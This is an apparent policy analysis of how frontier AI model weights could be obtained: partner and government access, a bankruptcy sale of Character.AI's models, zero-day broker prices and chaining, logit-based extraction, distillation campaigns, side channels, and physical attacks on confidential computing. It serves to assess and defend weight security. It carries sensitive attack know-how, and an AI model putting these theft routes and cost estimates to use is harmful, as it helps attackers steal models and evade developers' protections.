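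The April announcement doesn't mention weights, but the companies' October 2025 agreement did. It separated "research IP", meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, from other property, including architectures and weights. Microsoft's rights to the research methods were to end by 2030 at the latest. It kept its rights to the other property, so under that agreement it had a legal claim to use the weights. Nothing in the April announcement suggests that this changed.

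Microsoft therefore hosts a copy of any OpenAI model that runs in its data centers and has a license that probably covers the weights, which together come close to possession. The published terms do not specify whether Microsoft's staff can read the files or what happens to Microsoft's copies when the license ends.

The April agreement also lets OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider. In 2025, OpenAI had already arranged to run services on Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's business. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Using several hosts makes OpenAI less dependent on any one of them, but each host that runs a model needs a copy of its weights. Security researchers have gained access to customers' private models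 on other hosting services.

Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of the same deal. Shares alone don't entitle an investor to query, host or possess a model, so that access has to come from the contracts signed with the investment. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal, though it took no legal action. A partner with strong contract rights can thus influence where a developer's models run. Neither investor is publicly known to have used its position to demand weights, but a developer that relies on one company for money, chips and servers would find such a demand hard to refuse.

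### The sale of Character.AI

Bankruptcy can put all of a company's models on the market. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought to sell or license substantially all of its assets, free of existing claims, under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code.

Character.AI's Section 363 sale appears to include model weights. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists "AI models" among the assets going to the winning bidder, along with the brand, website and apps. It doesn't use the word "weights", but the buyer intends to keep the service running and would need the weights of any models that Character.AI runs itself. If the deal closes, the buyer will possess them. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

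Two other companies have narrower rights. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property for $20 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the license covers training and safety code but not finished models. If so, Disney gets no weights, though the company's announcement doesn't go into that detail. *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (Reuters, 2024) reports that Google has had a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's "large language model technology" since 2024. That wording could cover the weights or only the methods behind them.

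The winning bidder is Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which Dent (2026) calls a "mystery company" in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Faisal reports that it was formed in November, one day before Character.AI named it as the opening bidder, and that its sole owner is a fund managed by the New York firm Octave Advisors. Buyers often set up new companies for such purchases, and nothing suggests that this one is a front for anybody hostile. But anyone checking for a hostile buyer would have to identify both the fund that owns the company and the people whose money the fund invests.

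The opening offer of $10 million in cash equaled RAND's budget limit for a single OC4 operation. The winning bid, worth more than $32 million, was well within the limit for OC5. Character.AI isn't a leading developer, so its weights would be of modest value to a state. A leading developer's models would cost far more, and a government would probably intervene before a sale.

Most of the public argument has been about users' conversations. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its user data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the template contract contained none of these conditions and transferred the assets "as is". In the signed contract, Character.AI did make promises about privacy and age checks. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges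 on moving chats without further consent* that those promises expire when the sale closes, and that the contract requires a court order that places no obligations on the buyer without the buyer's agreement.

The states' objections may have had some effect, since Character.AI later said that no accounts of users under 18 would transfer. No comparable group of officials acts to protect weights. If a developer has only promised in a voluntary policy to protect its weights, a buyer could easily acquire them without having to keep that promise.

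### Compulsion in China and the United States

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law broadly requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. The articles don't mention AI models, so they don't distinguish between letting an agency query a model and giving it the weights.

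People disagree about how far the duty extends. Many Western officials believe a Chinese company could not refuse a request for its data. Others point to the phrase "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights. Because of the secrecy requirement, there is little public record of requests that could settle the matter.

The United States has no such general duty. It has narrower powers, and most of those that could reach a company's files involve a court. In 2013, a federal court ordered the email provider Lavabit to hand over its encryption keys, which protected every customer, so that the FBI could monitor one of them. Lavabit's owner closed the service, and an appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against him the next year. This is probably the closest American precedent for an order to hand over weights, because the government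 demanded a secret file that the whole business depended on.

Apple had more success in 2016, when it fought an order to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. The government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled how much help the government could demand.

A government can also get weights from the company that hosts them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud provider that receives a valid warrant must produce customer data that it controls, even if the servers are abroad. Courts can forbid the provider from telling the customer. Investigators might therefore obtain a copy of a foreign developer's weights from an American provider without the developer knowing, unless the developer had encrypted them with a key the provider didn't have.

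The U.S. government has at times required only information from developers. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to make developers of the most powerful models report who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. The order did not give the government a copy of the weights or the right to query the models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

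The clearest difference between the two countries is that American companies can challenge an order in court, sometimes publicly. The difference is smaller for intelligence orders, which can be secret in the United States too.

### The US actions of June 2026

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

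Early access could mean an account for government testers, a copy on government machines, or the weights themselves. Testers can learn a lot from an account alone, but outsiders can't confirm that an account is all the government gets. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

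The withdrawal took away customers' permission to query Anthropic's models but left the weights where they were, so it didn't in itself give the government any of the three forms of access. It did show how much pressure a government can apply, because a developer that can lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to agree to "voluntary" requests. Such a request falls between RAND's two entries because the developer's leaders consent, but under pressure.

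The feasibility scores don't cover demands from a developer's own government well, because RAND mostly assumed a foreign state acting in secret. The scores of 3 and 5 for leverage may fit a foreign intelligence service that hides behind an investment fund. But a developer's own government can make its demand openly, and an official with a valid court order may need less money than an amateur hacker.

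### When access is worth the added exposure

Much authorized access is useful and isn't theft in any ordinary sense. Government testers may find a dangerous ability before the public does. Armed forces may need a model on an isolated network, which means putting a copy there. Some safety tests can't be done with queries alone, such as those that examine a model's internal workings or check whether retraining removes its safeguards. A government may also have more experience guarding secrets than a young company.

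The objection is that every extra copy gives thieves another target, and every extra reader is another person to bribe or deceive. If four hosts each had an independent 5 percent chance of having their copy stolen in a given period, the chance of at least one theft would be about 19 percent. Government custody doesn't guarantee security either, since RAND's examples of severe breaches include breaches at several US intelligence agencies. But moving a copy from a weakly secured host to a well-secured one lowers the risk, so the risk depends on each host's security as well as the number of copies.

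The two sides disagree more about "access" in general than about access for a particular purpose. Testing a model through queries creates no new copy of the weights. If testers need to retrain the model or study its internals, they can often do so on the developer's own machines. Handing over the weights is hard to justify for testing alone, but easier to justify when the model has to run on a network the developer can't reach.

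### What can limit authorized access

Most technical controls check whether a person has permission, and in these cases the person does. If a chief executive approves a transfer, two authorized employees can unlock the files, and the logs will record a legitimate event. The company can raise the limit on outgoing data or ship encrypted drives along with the key. An alarm might still go off, but the people who respond work for the executive who approved the transfer.

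Reviewing a company's ownership helps if it happens early. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for vetting investors, and CFIUS, a US government committee, can review foreign investments on national security grounds. In 2019, under pressure from CFIUS, the Chinese company Kunlun agreed to sell the dating app Grindr, about three years after buying a majority of it. The sale ended Kunlun's ownership but could not have undone any copying of data before then. CFIUS also reviews only foreign investors, so it would not examine a domestic buyer who planned to copy data.

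Contracts can specify which form of access a partner gets, who may read the weights, where copies may be stored, and when the partner must delete them. They can also require a host to report government demands where the law allows it, and end a license if the partner's ownership changes. These terms work best against a partner with a reputation and assets to lose, and are much weaker against one secretly backed by a state. If a model leaks, a court can award money but can't undo the leak. A developer could also arrange in advance that any transfer of its weights in bankruptcy would need an outside party's approval, though creditors might object because this could lower the sale price.

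Hardware can enforce some of a contract's terms. With confidential computing, a developer could give a partner an encrypted copy of the model that runs only on approved chips, and keep control of the keys. The partner could then use the model but not copy readable weights, much as if the developer were hosting it. This doesn't suit a partner that needs to retrain the model freely. It also fails if another company buys the developer, because the keys come with the purchase, or if a court orders the developer to hand them over. Dividing the keys among several people or organizations would at least stop a single executive from secretly giving the weights away.

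## Market and disclosure records: zero-day vulnerabilities

An outsider without permission or an insider's help can still get in through a software flaw the vendor doesn't know about. RAND lists these zero-days twice and scores the two entries differently.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defenses start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
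| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |

RAND mainly has states in mind when it describes access to zero-days at scale, because a state can pass a law that gives it early access to flaws or secretly listen to the specialists who discuss them.

### From flaw to exploit

A flaw is a mistake in a program, such as using a piece of memory after releasing it. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. Its developer has to trigger the flaw, make use of the resulting error, and get the exploit to work reliably on the versions that targets run. A 2017 RAND study of more than 200 zero-days found that developers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017).

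An attacker often needs more than one exploit. A browser, for example, runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps them away from the rest of the computer, so an attacker who takes over a page needs a second exploit to get out. Brokers call a complete set of exploits a full chain. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), reports that some of the phone attacks researchers discovered in 2025 chained three or more flaws.

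An attacker stealing model weights might need one exploit to get through a company's firewall, another to gain administrator rights on a Linux server, and a third to break out of a virtual machine.

### What brokers offer

In 2024, RAND put the price of one zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the product. One marketplace claimed to have received more than 15,000 submissions in eight years.

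The top offers have since risen. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, buys zero-days and sells them to institutional clients. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* collected its published offers in early 2026, including these:

| Target | What the exploit must do | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Take over the phone with no action by the user | $5 million to $7 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | Take over the computer (full chain) | $1.5 million |
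| VMware ESXi or Microsoft Hyper-V | Escape from a virtual machine | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint | Run code on the server | $250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network devices | Run code on the device | $100,000 |
| Linux | Give an ordinary user higher privileges | $100,000 |

Buyers offer the most for phone exploits, but weights aren't kept on phones. At these prices, the thief's three exploits would cost $700,000, which is within RAND's $1 million budget for an OC3 operation. TrendAI, a security company, argues that exploits for firewalls and similar devices are underpriced for the access they give.

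These figures are what Crowdfense offers to pay researchers, and its clients presumably pay more. Crowdfense might also refuse to sell to a criminal group at any price.

### What a list price shows

A broker's list price is an offer to buy, so the broker can advertise a huge sum and pay nothing if nobody delivers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a research site's ranking of price evidence, places broker lists below leaked documents, government statements and press reports, and marks them "offer only". Crowdfense's 2024 program had a total budget of $30 million, enough for about four iPhone exploit chains at the top price. According to Security Affairs, Crowdfense pays in full only for complete chains or capabilities that are exclusive and previously unreported.

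List prices can also be lower than what brokers actually pay. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for phone exploits when Crowdfense's public list went up to only $3 million. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive said that Crowdfense and another rival, Zerodium, were probably paying more than their outdated lists showed. He had an interest in making the market look expensive, but buyers have reasons to keep real prices private.

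The price lists are better evidence of relative prices and long-term trends. Fortune (2016) reported that Zerodium had offered $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015 and then halved the offer. Crowdfense's current offer is at least ten times the reduced offer. Red Hot Cyber attributes the recent rise partly to demand and partly to better security, which makes devices harder to hack.

Few actual payments are public. One of the better documented is the $900,000 that the security company Azimuth received for unlocking the iPhone at the center of the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple.

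Secrecy accounts for much of an exploit's price. At Pwn2Own, a hacking contest whose organizers report the flaws to vendors, a chain of phone exploits earned up to $250,000 in 2023. Crowdfense offers at least 20 times as much for an exploit that its clients can keep using. Vendors have raised their rewards in response to the threat from spyware. *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an announcement that Apple doubled its top award to $2 million in 2025, with bonuses that can more than double it again.

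### The Trenchant case

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defense company L3Harris that develops hacking tools. He admitted taking at least eight exploits or exploit components, which prosecutors said were only for the US government and its allies, CyberScoop reports. He sold them to Operation Zero, a broker that claims to resell exploits to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025).

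In 2025, Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft, and in 2026 a US court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison. The Treasury Department announced sanctions the same day, Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

The price was up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. That averages at most $500,000 per item, far below $20 million, though some of the items were only components and a thief may have to accept less than an honest seller would.

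The case also shows that an attacker can skip most of the work by buying tools. RAND attributes expertise years ahead of public knowledge only to OC5 attackers, but here a single insider sold tools built for some of the world's most capable intelligence services for less than the $10 million budget of one OC4 operation.

### How long exploits last

An exploit loses most of its value once the vendor fixes the flaw. The vendor may find the flaw itself, or learn of it from another researcher or after a victim detects an attack. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) explains that buyers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying, and that the longer they wait, the more likely it is to stop working.

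RAND's 2017 study found that zero-days lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery. The median was about five years, so a minority of very long-lived flaws raised the average. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

All the flaws came from one research group and dated from 2002 to 2016. The public still didn't know about 40 percent of them, so the researchers had to estimate how long those would last. The figures are a poor guide to popular products today, because AI tools now search those products for flaws. D'Antoine, whose firm works in offensive security, calls exploits for such products "half-days" because they may expire soon.

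The average lifespan of an exploit determines how many new ones an attacker needs each year to maintain a stockpile. A state that wanted to keep 50 working exploits would have to replace about seven a year if they lasted 6.9 years on average, but all 50 if they lasted only one year. Shorter lifespans would therefore make large stockpiles harder to maintain, unless attackers could also find flaws much faster.

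States can also lose exploits to one another. RAND reports that a Chinese group acquired EpMe, a US National Security Agency (NSA) exploit, and used it at least four years before its discovery. The NSA reportedly knew for years about the flaw behind EternalBlue, a Windows exploit. After the exploit leaked in 2017, other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware worldwide.

### Zero-days caught in use

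Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a fix was public. By that definition, Charrier and colleagues found 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Forty-three of the 90 were in business software and equipment, the highest number and share so far. Of those 43, 21 were in security and networking products, which sit between a company and the internet.

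Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of attacker. Commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools to governments, definitely or probably used 18 of them, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Charrier and colleagues attribute at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups and nine to criminals seeking money. In one criminal campaign, attackers exploited Oracle's business software weeks before a fix was available, then emailed executives at many companies, claiming to have stolen their data.

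These figures fit RAND's scores for OC3, which are 4 for access to individual zero-days and 2 for access at scale. Criminals can clearly get individual zero-days, but nine in a year across all known groups doesn't suggest that any one group has dozens.

The count includes only flaws that somebody detected and disclosed. All 90 now have fixes, so a state's best working exploits are missing. Google thinks its figure of 14 zero-days in edge devices such as firewalls and routers is probably too low, because most of these devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders on laptops and servers. A fall in the count can also be misleading. Browser zero-days dropped below 10 percent of the total, which Google attributes partly to more secure browsers and partly to attackers who hide better.

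The average number of zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) calls this increase marginal, although it is more than a third. The number of exploited flaws of all kinds rose faster, from 10.5 to 18 a month. Google's explanation is that attackers are quickly turning published flaws into exploits, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). An AI company that worries about zero-days but installs updates slowly is therefore neglecting the faster-growing problem, attacks on flaws that are already public.

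Stolen source code may lead to more zero-days later. Charrier and colleagues describe a Chinese campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including code, which the attackers could search for flaws in products that other companies use.

### Reporting rules in China and the United States

RAND's main example of access at scale is a Chinese law that it describes as requiring people to report zero-days to the state before they tell the vendor. RAND also cites reports that the state uses this information for attacks. The regulation, which took effect in 2021, is somewhat narrower than RAND's description. It requires vendors to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, but only encourages independent researchers to do so. Still, RAND reasonably expects that when people in China report a zero-day, the state can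 usually get hold of it before a fix exists.

These flaws differ from those in a secret stockpile because the vendor often knows about them and is already working on a fix. If the ministry received 20 useful reports a month and each fix took three months, the state would know of about 60 unpatched flaws at any time, though the set would keep changing. If fixes took one month, it would know of only 20.

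Faster fixes would therefore weaken this source even if China kept its rule. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, has traditionally given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The team will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). The deadline covers only flaws that Project Zero reports, and if a vendor misses it, any attacker can learn of the flaw before customers have a fix.

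Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US officials decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw the government has learned of or keep it secret for intelligence or other operations. The choice depends heavily on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a presentation of RAND's study, Ablon (2017) defines the "collision rate" as the share of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. If the rate is high, a secret flaw soon stops being useful and a rival may already be using it, while disclosing a flaw when the rate is low gives up an advantage that could last for years.

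The American process creates a conflict for AI security, because a Linux flaw that the government keeps secret to spy abroad also leaves American AI developers exposed. They can't prepare for a flaw they don't know exists. Outsiders can't tell how many such flaws the American or Chinese government holds. TrendAI notes that most of China's once-public buying programs are now hidden because of recent rules.

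### Two zero-days against fifty

A simple model shows why RAND treats an attacker with 50 zero-days separately from one with two. Suppose four layers of defense protect the weights, and any given exploit has a 5 percent chance of working against any given layer. The chance that an attacker with *n* exploits has at least one that works against a particular layer is 1 − 0.95^*n*, and the chance of beating all four layers is (1 − 0.95^*n*)^4.

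| Exploits held | One layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 percent | Almost zero |
| 10 | 40 percent | 16 percent | 3 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 20 | 64 percent | 41 percent | 17 percent | 3 percent |
| 50 | 92 percent | 85 percent | 73 percent | 53 percent |

With four layers, an attacker with 25 times as many exploits is about 8,000 times as likely to succeed. Increasing the layers from four to eight nearly eliminates the threat from an attacker with 10 exploits, but an attacker with 50 still has a slightly better than even chance of success. To defend against a large stockpile, a developer therefore has to both add layers and make each one harder to exploit, for example by running less software on it.

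The 5 percent figure is invented, and the model treats every exploit's chance against every layer as independent. That assumption fails when layers share software. If all four run on the same version of Linux, one exploit might defeat them all. In the extreme case the four layers amount to one, which raises the chance of success from 0.01 to 10 percent for an attacker with two exploits, and from 73 to 92 percent for an attacker with 50. So a company that builds its layers from the same software loses most of its protection against the weaker attacker, whom it had the best chance of stopping.

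Attackers also choose exploits to suit the target, so 5 percent would be too low for a state that has studied a company's systems. But an attack on one layer may alert the defenders before the attacker reaches the next. The model also leaves out every way to bypass a layer without an exploit, such as a bribe or a stolen login.

### Why price is a poor guide to a state's costs

Security teams often estimate the difficulty of an attack from the price of the exploit. RAND's example is a $500,000 exploit for Chrome. The estimate makes some sense for a criminal group that must buy an exploit for a single theft, but not for a state that can reuse one it already has.

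For the state, the main added cost of using the exploit is the risk of losing it. If a Chrome chain costs $1.5 million to replace and each use has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the expected cost of one more use is about $30,000, plus the cost of running the operation. Groups that share an exploit also spread its original cost over more operations. Charrier and colleagues see signs that Chinese espionage groups increasingly distribute exploits among themselves, and TrendAI cites campaigns that used one exploit for a network device against hundreds of victims.

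An exploit can also be worth more to a state than its market price. A state may have only one exploit for a particular system and want to save it for a military target. Using it against an AI company would then mean giving up an exploit the state can't quickly replace. The decision depends on how much the state wants the weights, and a company with a leading model can't assume it will be a low priority.

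## Laboratory experiments: copying through queries, leaked signals and moving the file

An attacker can use a zero-day to break into a company's machines, but some routes on RAND's list need no break-in because they use a model's answers or signals its hardware gives off. A thief who does break in still has to get a file of several terabytes out unnoticed. Most of the evidence on these subjects comes from experiments, usually on small models or with help that a real thief wouldn't have.

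### Why answers carry information about weights

A language model turns the text it receives into a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer multiplies that list by a table of weights to score every token in the vocabulary. The model then picks a token with a high score. The scores depend on the weights, so every answer reveals a little about the weights.

Suppose the hidden state for a prompt *p* is *g*(*p*), a list of *h* numbers, and *W* is the last layer's table of weights. The scores are then *W* · *g*(*p*). With a vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens, each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but the lists can vary in only *h* independent directions. Someone who collects slightly more than *h* complete lists will find that each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and so learns *h*, the width of the model. They can also recover *W* from the same lists,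 up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they found for all five models were correct. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layer of one version of GPT-3.5 would cost under $2,000, but didn't extract it.

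This is the most realistic of the extraction experiments because the target was a real commercial service. But the last layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last layer holds about 2 percent of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.4 percent in the 65-billion version. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the next one, because the steps before the last layer aren't simple multiplications.

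The attack also depended on options that let customers see or adjust token probabilities. OpenAI and Google restricted those options after the researchers warned them. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies, concludes that interface design directly determines how well a provider can keep its model confidential.

A customer who sees only text learns much less. Each token, chosen from 100,000, conveys at most about 17 bits, so extracting a terabyte of weights would take at least 480 billion tokens of output. RAND estimated that limiting each login to 100 tokens per second would probably stretch an extraction to months. With text alone, extraction at that rate would take about 150 years.

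An attacker with 10,000 accounts could collect the same number of tokens in under a week. At RAND's 2024 price, the tokens would cost about $2.4 million, which is within the budget for an OC4 operation. Limits on single accounts are therefore not enough to prevent this. The bigger obstacle for the attacker is that nobody has published a way to work out a large model's weights from such answers.

### Extraction research since 2024

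Later work has reached deeper into the network, but under conditions that are easier for the attacker. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) shows how to recover the structure of a feed-forward network, a component that appears in every block of a language model and contains a large share of its weights. The attacker chooses the numbers that go into the component and sees the raw numbers that come out. A paying customer can do neither, because customers send text to the whole model and read the text it returns.

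*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) goes further, but several of its steps used hidden values inside the network and the true weights of earlier layers, so it calls its results "assisted extraction". *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, but in a simplified setting that it says has no immediate implications.

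The networks that have been completely extracted are also much smaller than large language models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reports that one of the larger complete extractions involved a network of 1.2 million parameters. A model with 1.8 trillion parameters is 1.5 million times larger. The small network also used a simple type of unit whose sharp bends reveal its weights, while modern language models mostly use smoother units.

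Research published since 2024 supports the RAND experts who thought extraction was infeasible, at least for copying a complete leading model through its public interface. The score of 3 for OC5 is hard to justify unless states have much better methods than academics. That is possible, but there is no public evidence for it.

### Distillation and the campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In distillation, the imitator collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones, without trying to find the original weights. The new model may be smaller or have a different architecture. It learns only what the imitator's questions cover, so a copy trained on answers about programming may be no better at chemistry.

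RAND scored distillation 1-1-2-2-3 from OC1 to OC5, which gives even a standard state operation (OC4) only a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. Developers have since reported large-scale attempts. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax.

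These are accusations against competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training its R1 model on OpenAI's answers. If Anthropic's figures are right, collecting answers is well within a determined company's means. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and $10 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would cost $320,000, less than a third of the OC3 budget, not counting the cost of training the imitation model.

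It is less clear how much the imitator gains. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that found imitation mostly copies a model's style and rarely its knowledge or ability. Brown and colleagues also note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the original. But in January 2025 DeepSeek greatly improved several smaller models at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. DeepSeek had access to R1's full reasoning, whereas most commercial developers now hide or summarize their models' reasoning. That would explain why the campaign Google described targeted the reasoning.

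The 2024 scores for OC3 and OC4 therefore look too low if success means a useful imitation in a few subjects, but they may be right if it means matching the whole model.

Distillation is hard to stop because each question can look like an ordinary customer's. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as traffic monitoring, since a signal too weak to notice in one question may build up over many. RAND's SL3 benchmark also requires a company to look for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account. When 16 million exchanges are spread across 24,000 accounts, each account averages fewer than 700, so a limit per account would have to be very low to matter.

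### Whether imitation is weight theft

Researchers often use "model stealing" both for copying a model's behavior and for recovering its weights or design details. *JudgeStealer* (2026) calls the first functionality extraction and the second component extraction. *Extraction meets Distillation* makes the same distinction and points out that two models can give the same answers on a test without having the same weights.

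RAND put distillation on its list because it defined its subject as the theft, copying "or mimicry" of weights. This is reasonable, because if a model can help someone build a weapon, an imitation with the same ability is about as dangerous as a stolen copy, and the developer can't withdraw either one. The imitation may also lack the original's safeguards, since the imitator decides what to train on.

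It is better to count theft of the weights separately from distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers. A thief with the weights has everything the model can do, including abilities nobody has asked about, and can start using it at once. An imitator has to pay for training and usually gets a less capable model. The defenses differ too. Encryption, guards and upload limits protect the file, but they don't stop a customer from saving the answers. Account checks are aimed at that customer and don't prevent someone from copying the file. A company could keep its weights secure and still lose much of its lead through distillation, so a company that claims to have reached a security level should specify which of the two the claim covers.

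### Leaked signals and the size of a key

Side channels threaten the keys that protect weights much more than the weights themselves, because keys are far smaller. A terabyte of weights would take about 254 years to leak at one kilobit per second, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about four minutes at only one bit per second. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted file.

RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to pick up a computer's electrical signals from outside the room and recover decryption keys. Others have sent data out of isolated computers as ultrasound from internal speakers or as radio signals from cables, which requires getting malicious software onto the machine first. All of these methods are better suited to stealing a key than a large file.

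Experiments on AI hardware have concentrated on small devices. The BarraCUDA attack, published in 2025, recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which contain graphics chips for robots and cameras, by measuring their electromagnetic signals. The researchers could place a probe right beside the chip and run the chip repeatedly. In a data center, thousands of larger chips work on many requests at once, and an attacker would have to get a probe past physical security. The attack shows that graphics chips leak information about weights, but it does not show that anyone could steal a leading model this way.

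Some side channels work over the internet. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2024 audit of 17 commercial providers, in which researchers measured how quickly the services answered. Eight of the providers stored parts of earlier requests to save time, and seven of those shared this data among users. From the timing, the researchers also learned a basic fact about the architecture of one OpenAI model, which would be useful to someone trying to steal the weights but reveals far less than the weights themselves.

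*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) studies a hidden circuit that a dishonest chip designer or factory might add to a wireless device. The circuit reads the weights from the device's memory and hides one byte in each Wi-Fi transmission, and a nearby receiver collects the bytes. The largest of the four models tested leaked in under two hours.

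That result doesn't apply to data centers. The four models were small, built for tasks such as recognizing images, and the test board had no AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. At one byte per transmission and 1,000 transmissions per second, sending a terabyte would take about 32 years. Servers in a data center normally communicate by cable, and under RAND's SL4 benchmark, companies remove Wi-Fi parts from the machines that hold weights. The study is more relevant to phones, cameras and other devices that hold private models and are used in public places. A malicious circuit in a server chip could still be dangerous if it leaked a key.

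### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is supposed to protect weights even from the people who run the machine. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three attacks on it, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker puts a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the others cost under $1,000.

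TEE.fail is the most relevant to AI companies because it worked against current server memory and protected areas on both Intel and AMD processors. The researchers extracted the secret keys used in attestation, the check a developer relies on before releasing any secrets. An attacker with those keys can fake the check. They also showed that this undermines the protection of NVIDIA's AI chips, which relies partly on the processor beside them. A developer could then send its decryption key to a machine that only appears to be protected.

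These experiments match data center conditions fairly closely, since the researchers attacked the kinds of processor that cloud providers use. However, the researchers could open the server, which an outside hacker can't do. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to resist this kind of attack. The results therefore matter most for a developer that wants protection from its cloud provider's staff, or from a government that can enter the building. RAND was right in 2024 to ask for physical protection as well as encryption.

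### How long the file takes to leave

However a thief reaches the weights, they still have to move a large file out. Uploading a terabyte at one megabit per second takes about 93 days, so limiting upload speed gives defenders another chance to stop the theft if they missed the break-in.

RAND suggests limits on how much data can leave at three security levels. At SL3, a company can let researchers run any code on the weights if the total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL4, hardware must limit all network output from the protected system to perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network in any form.

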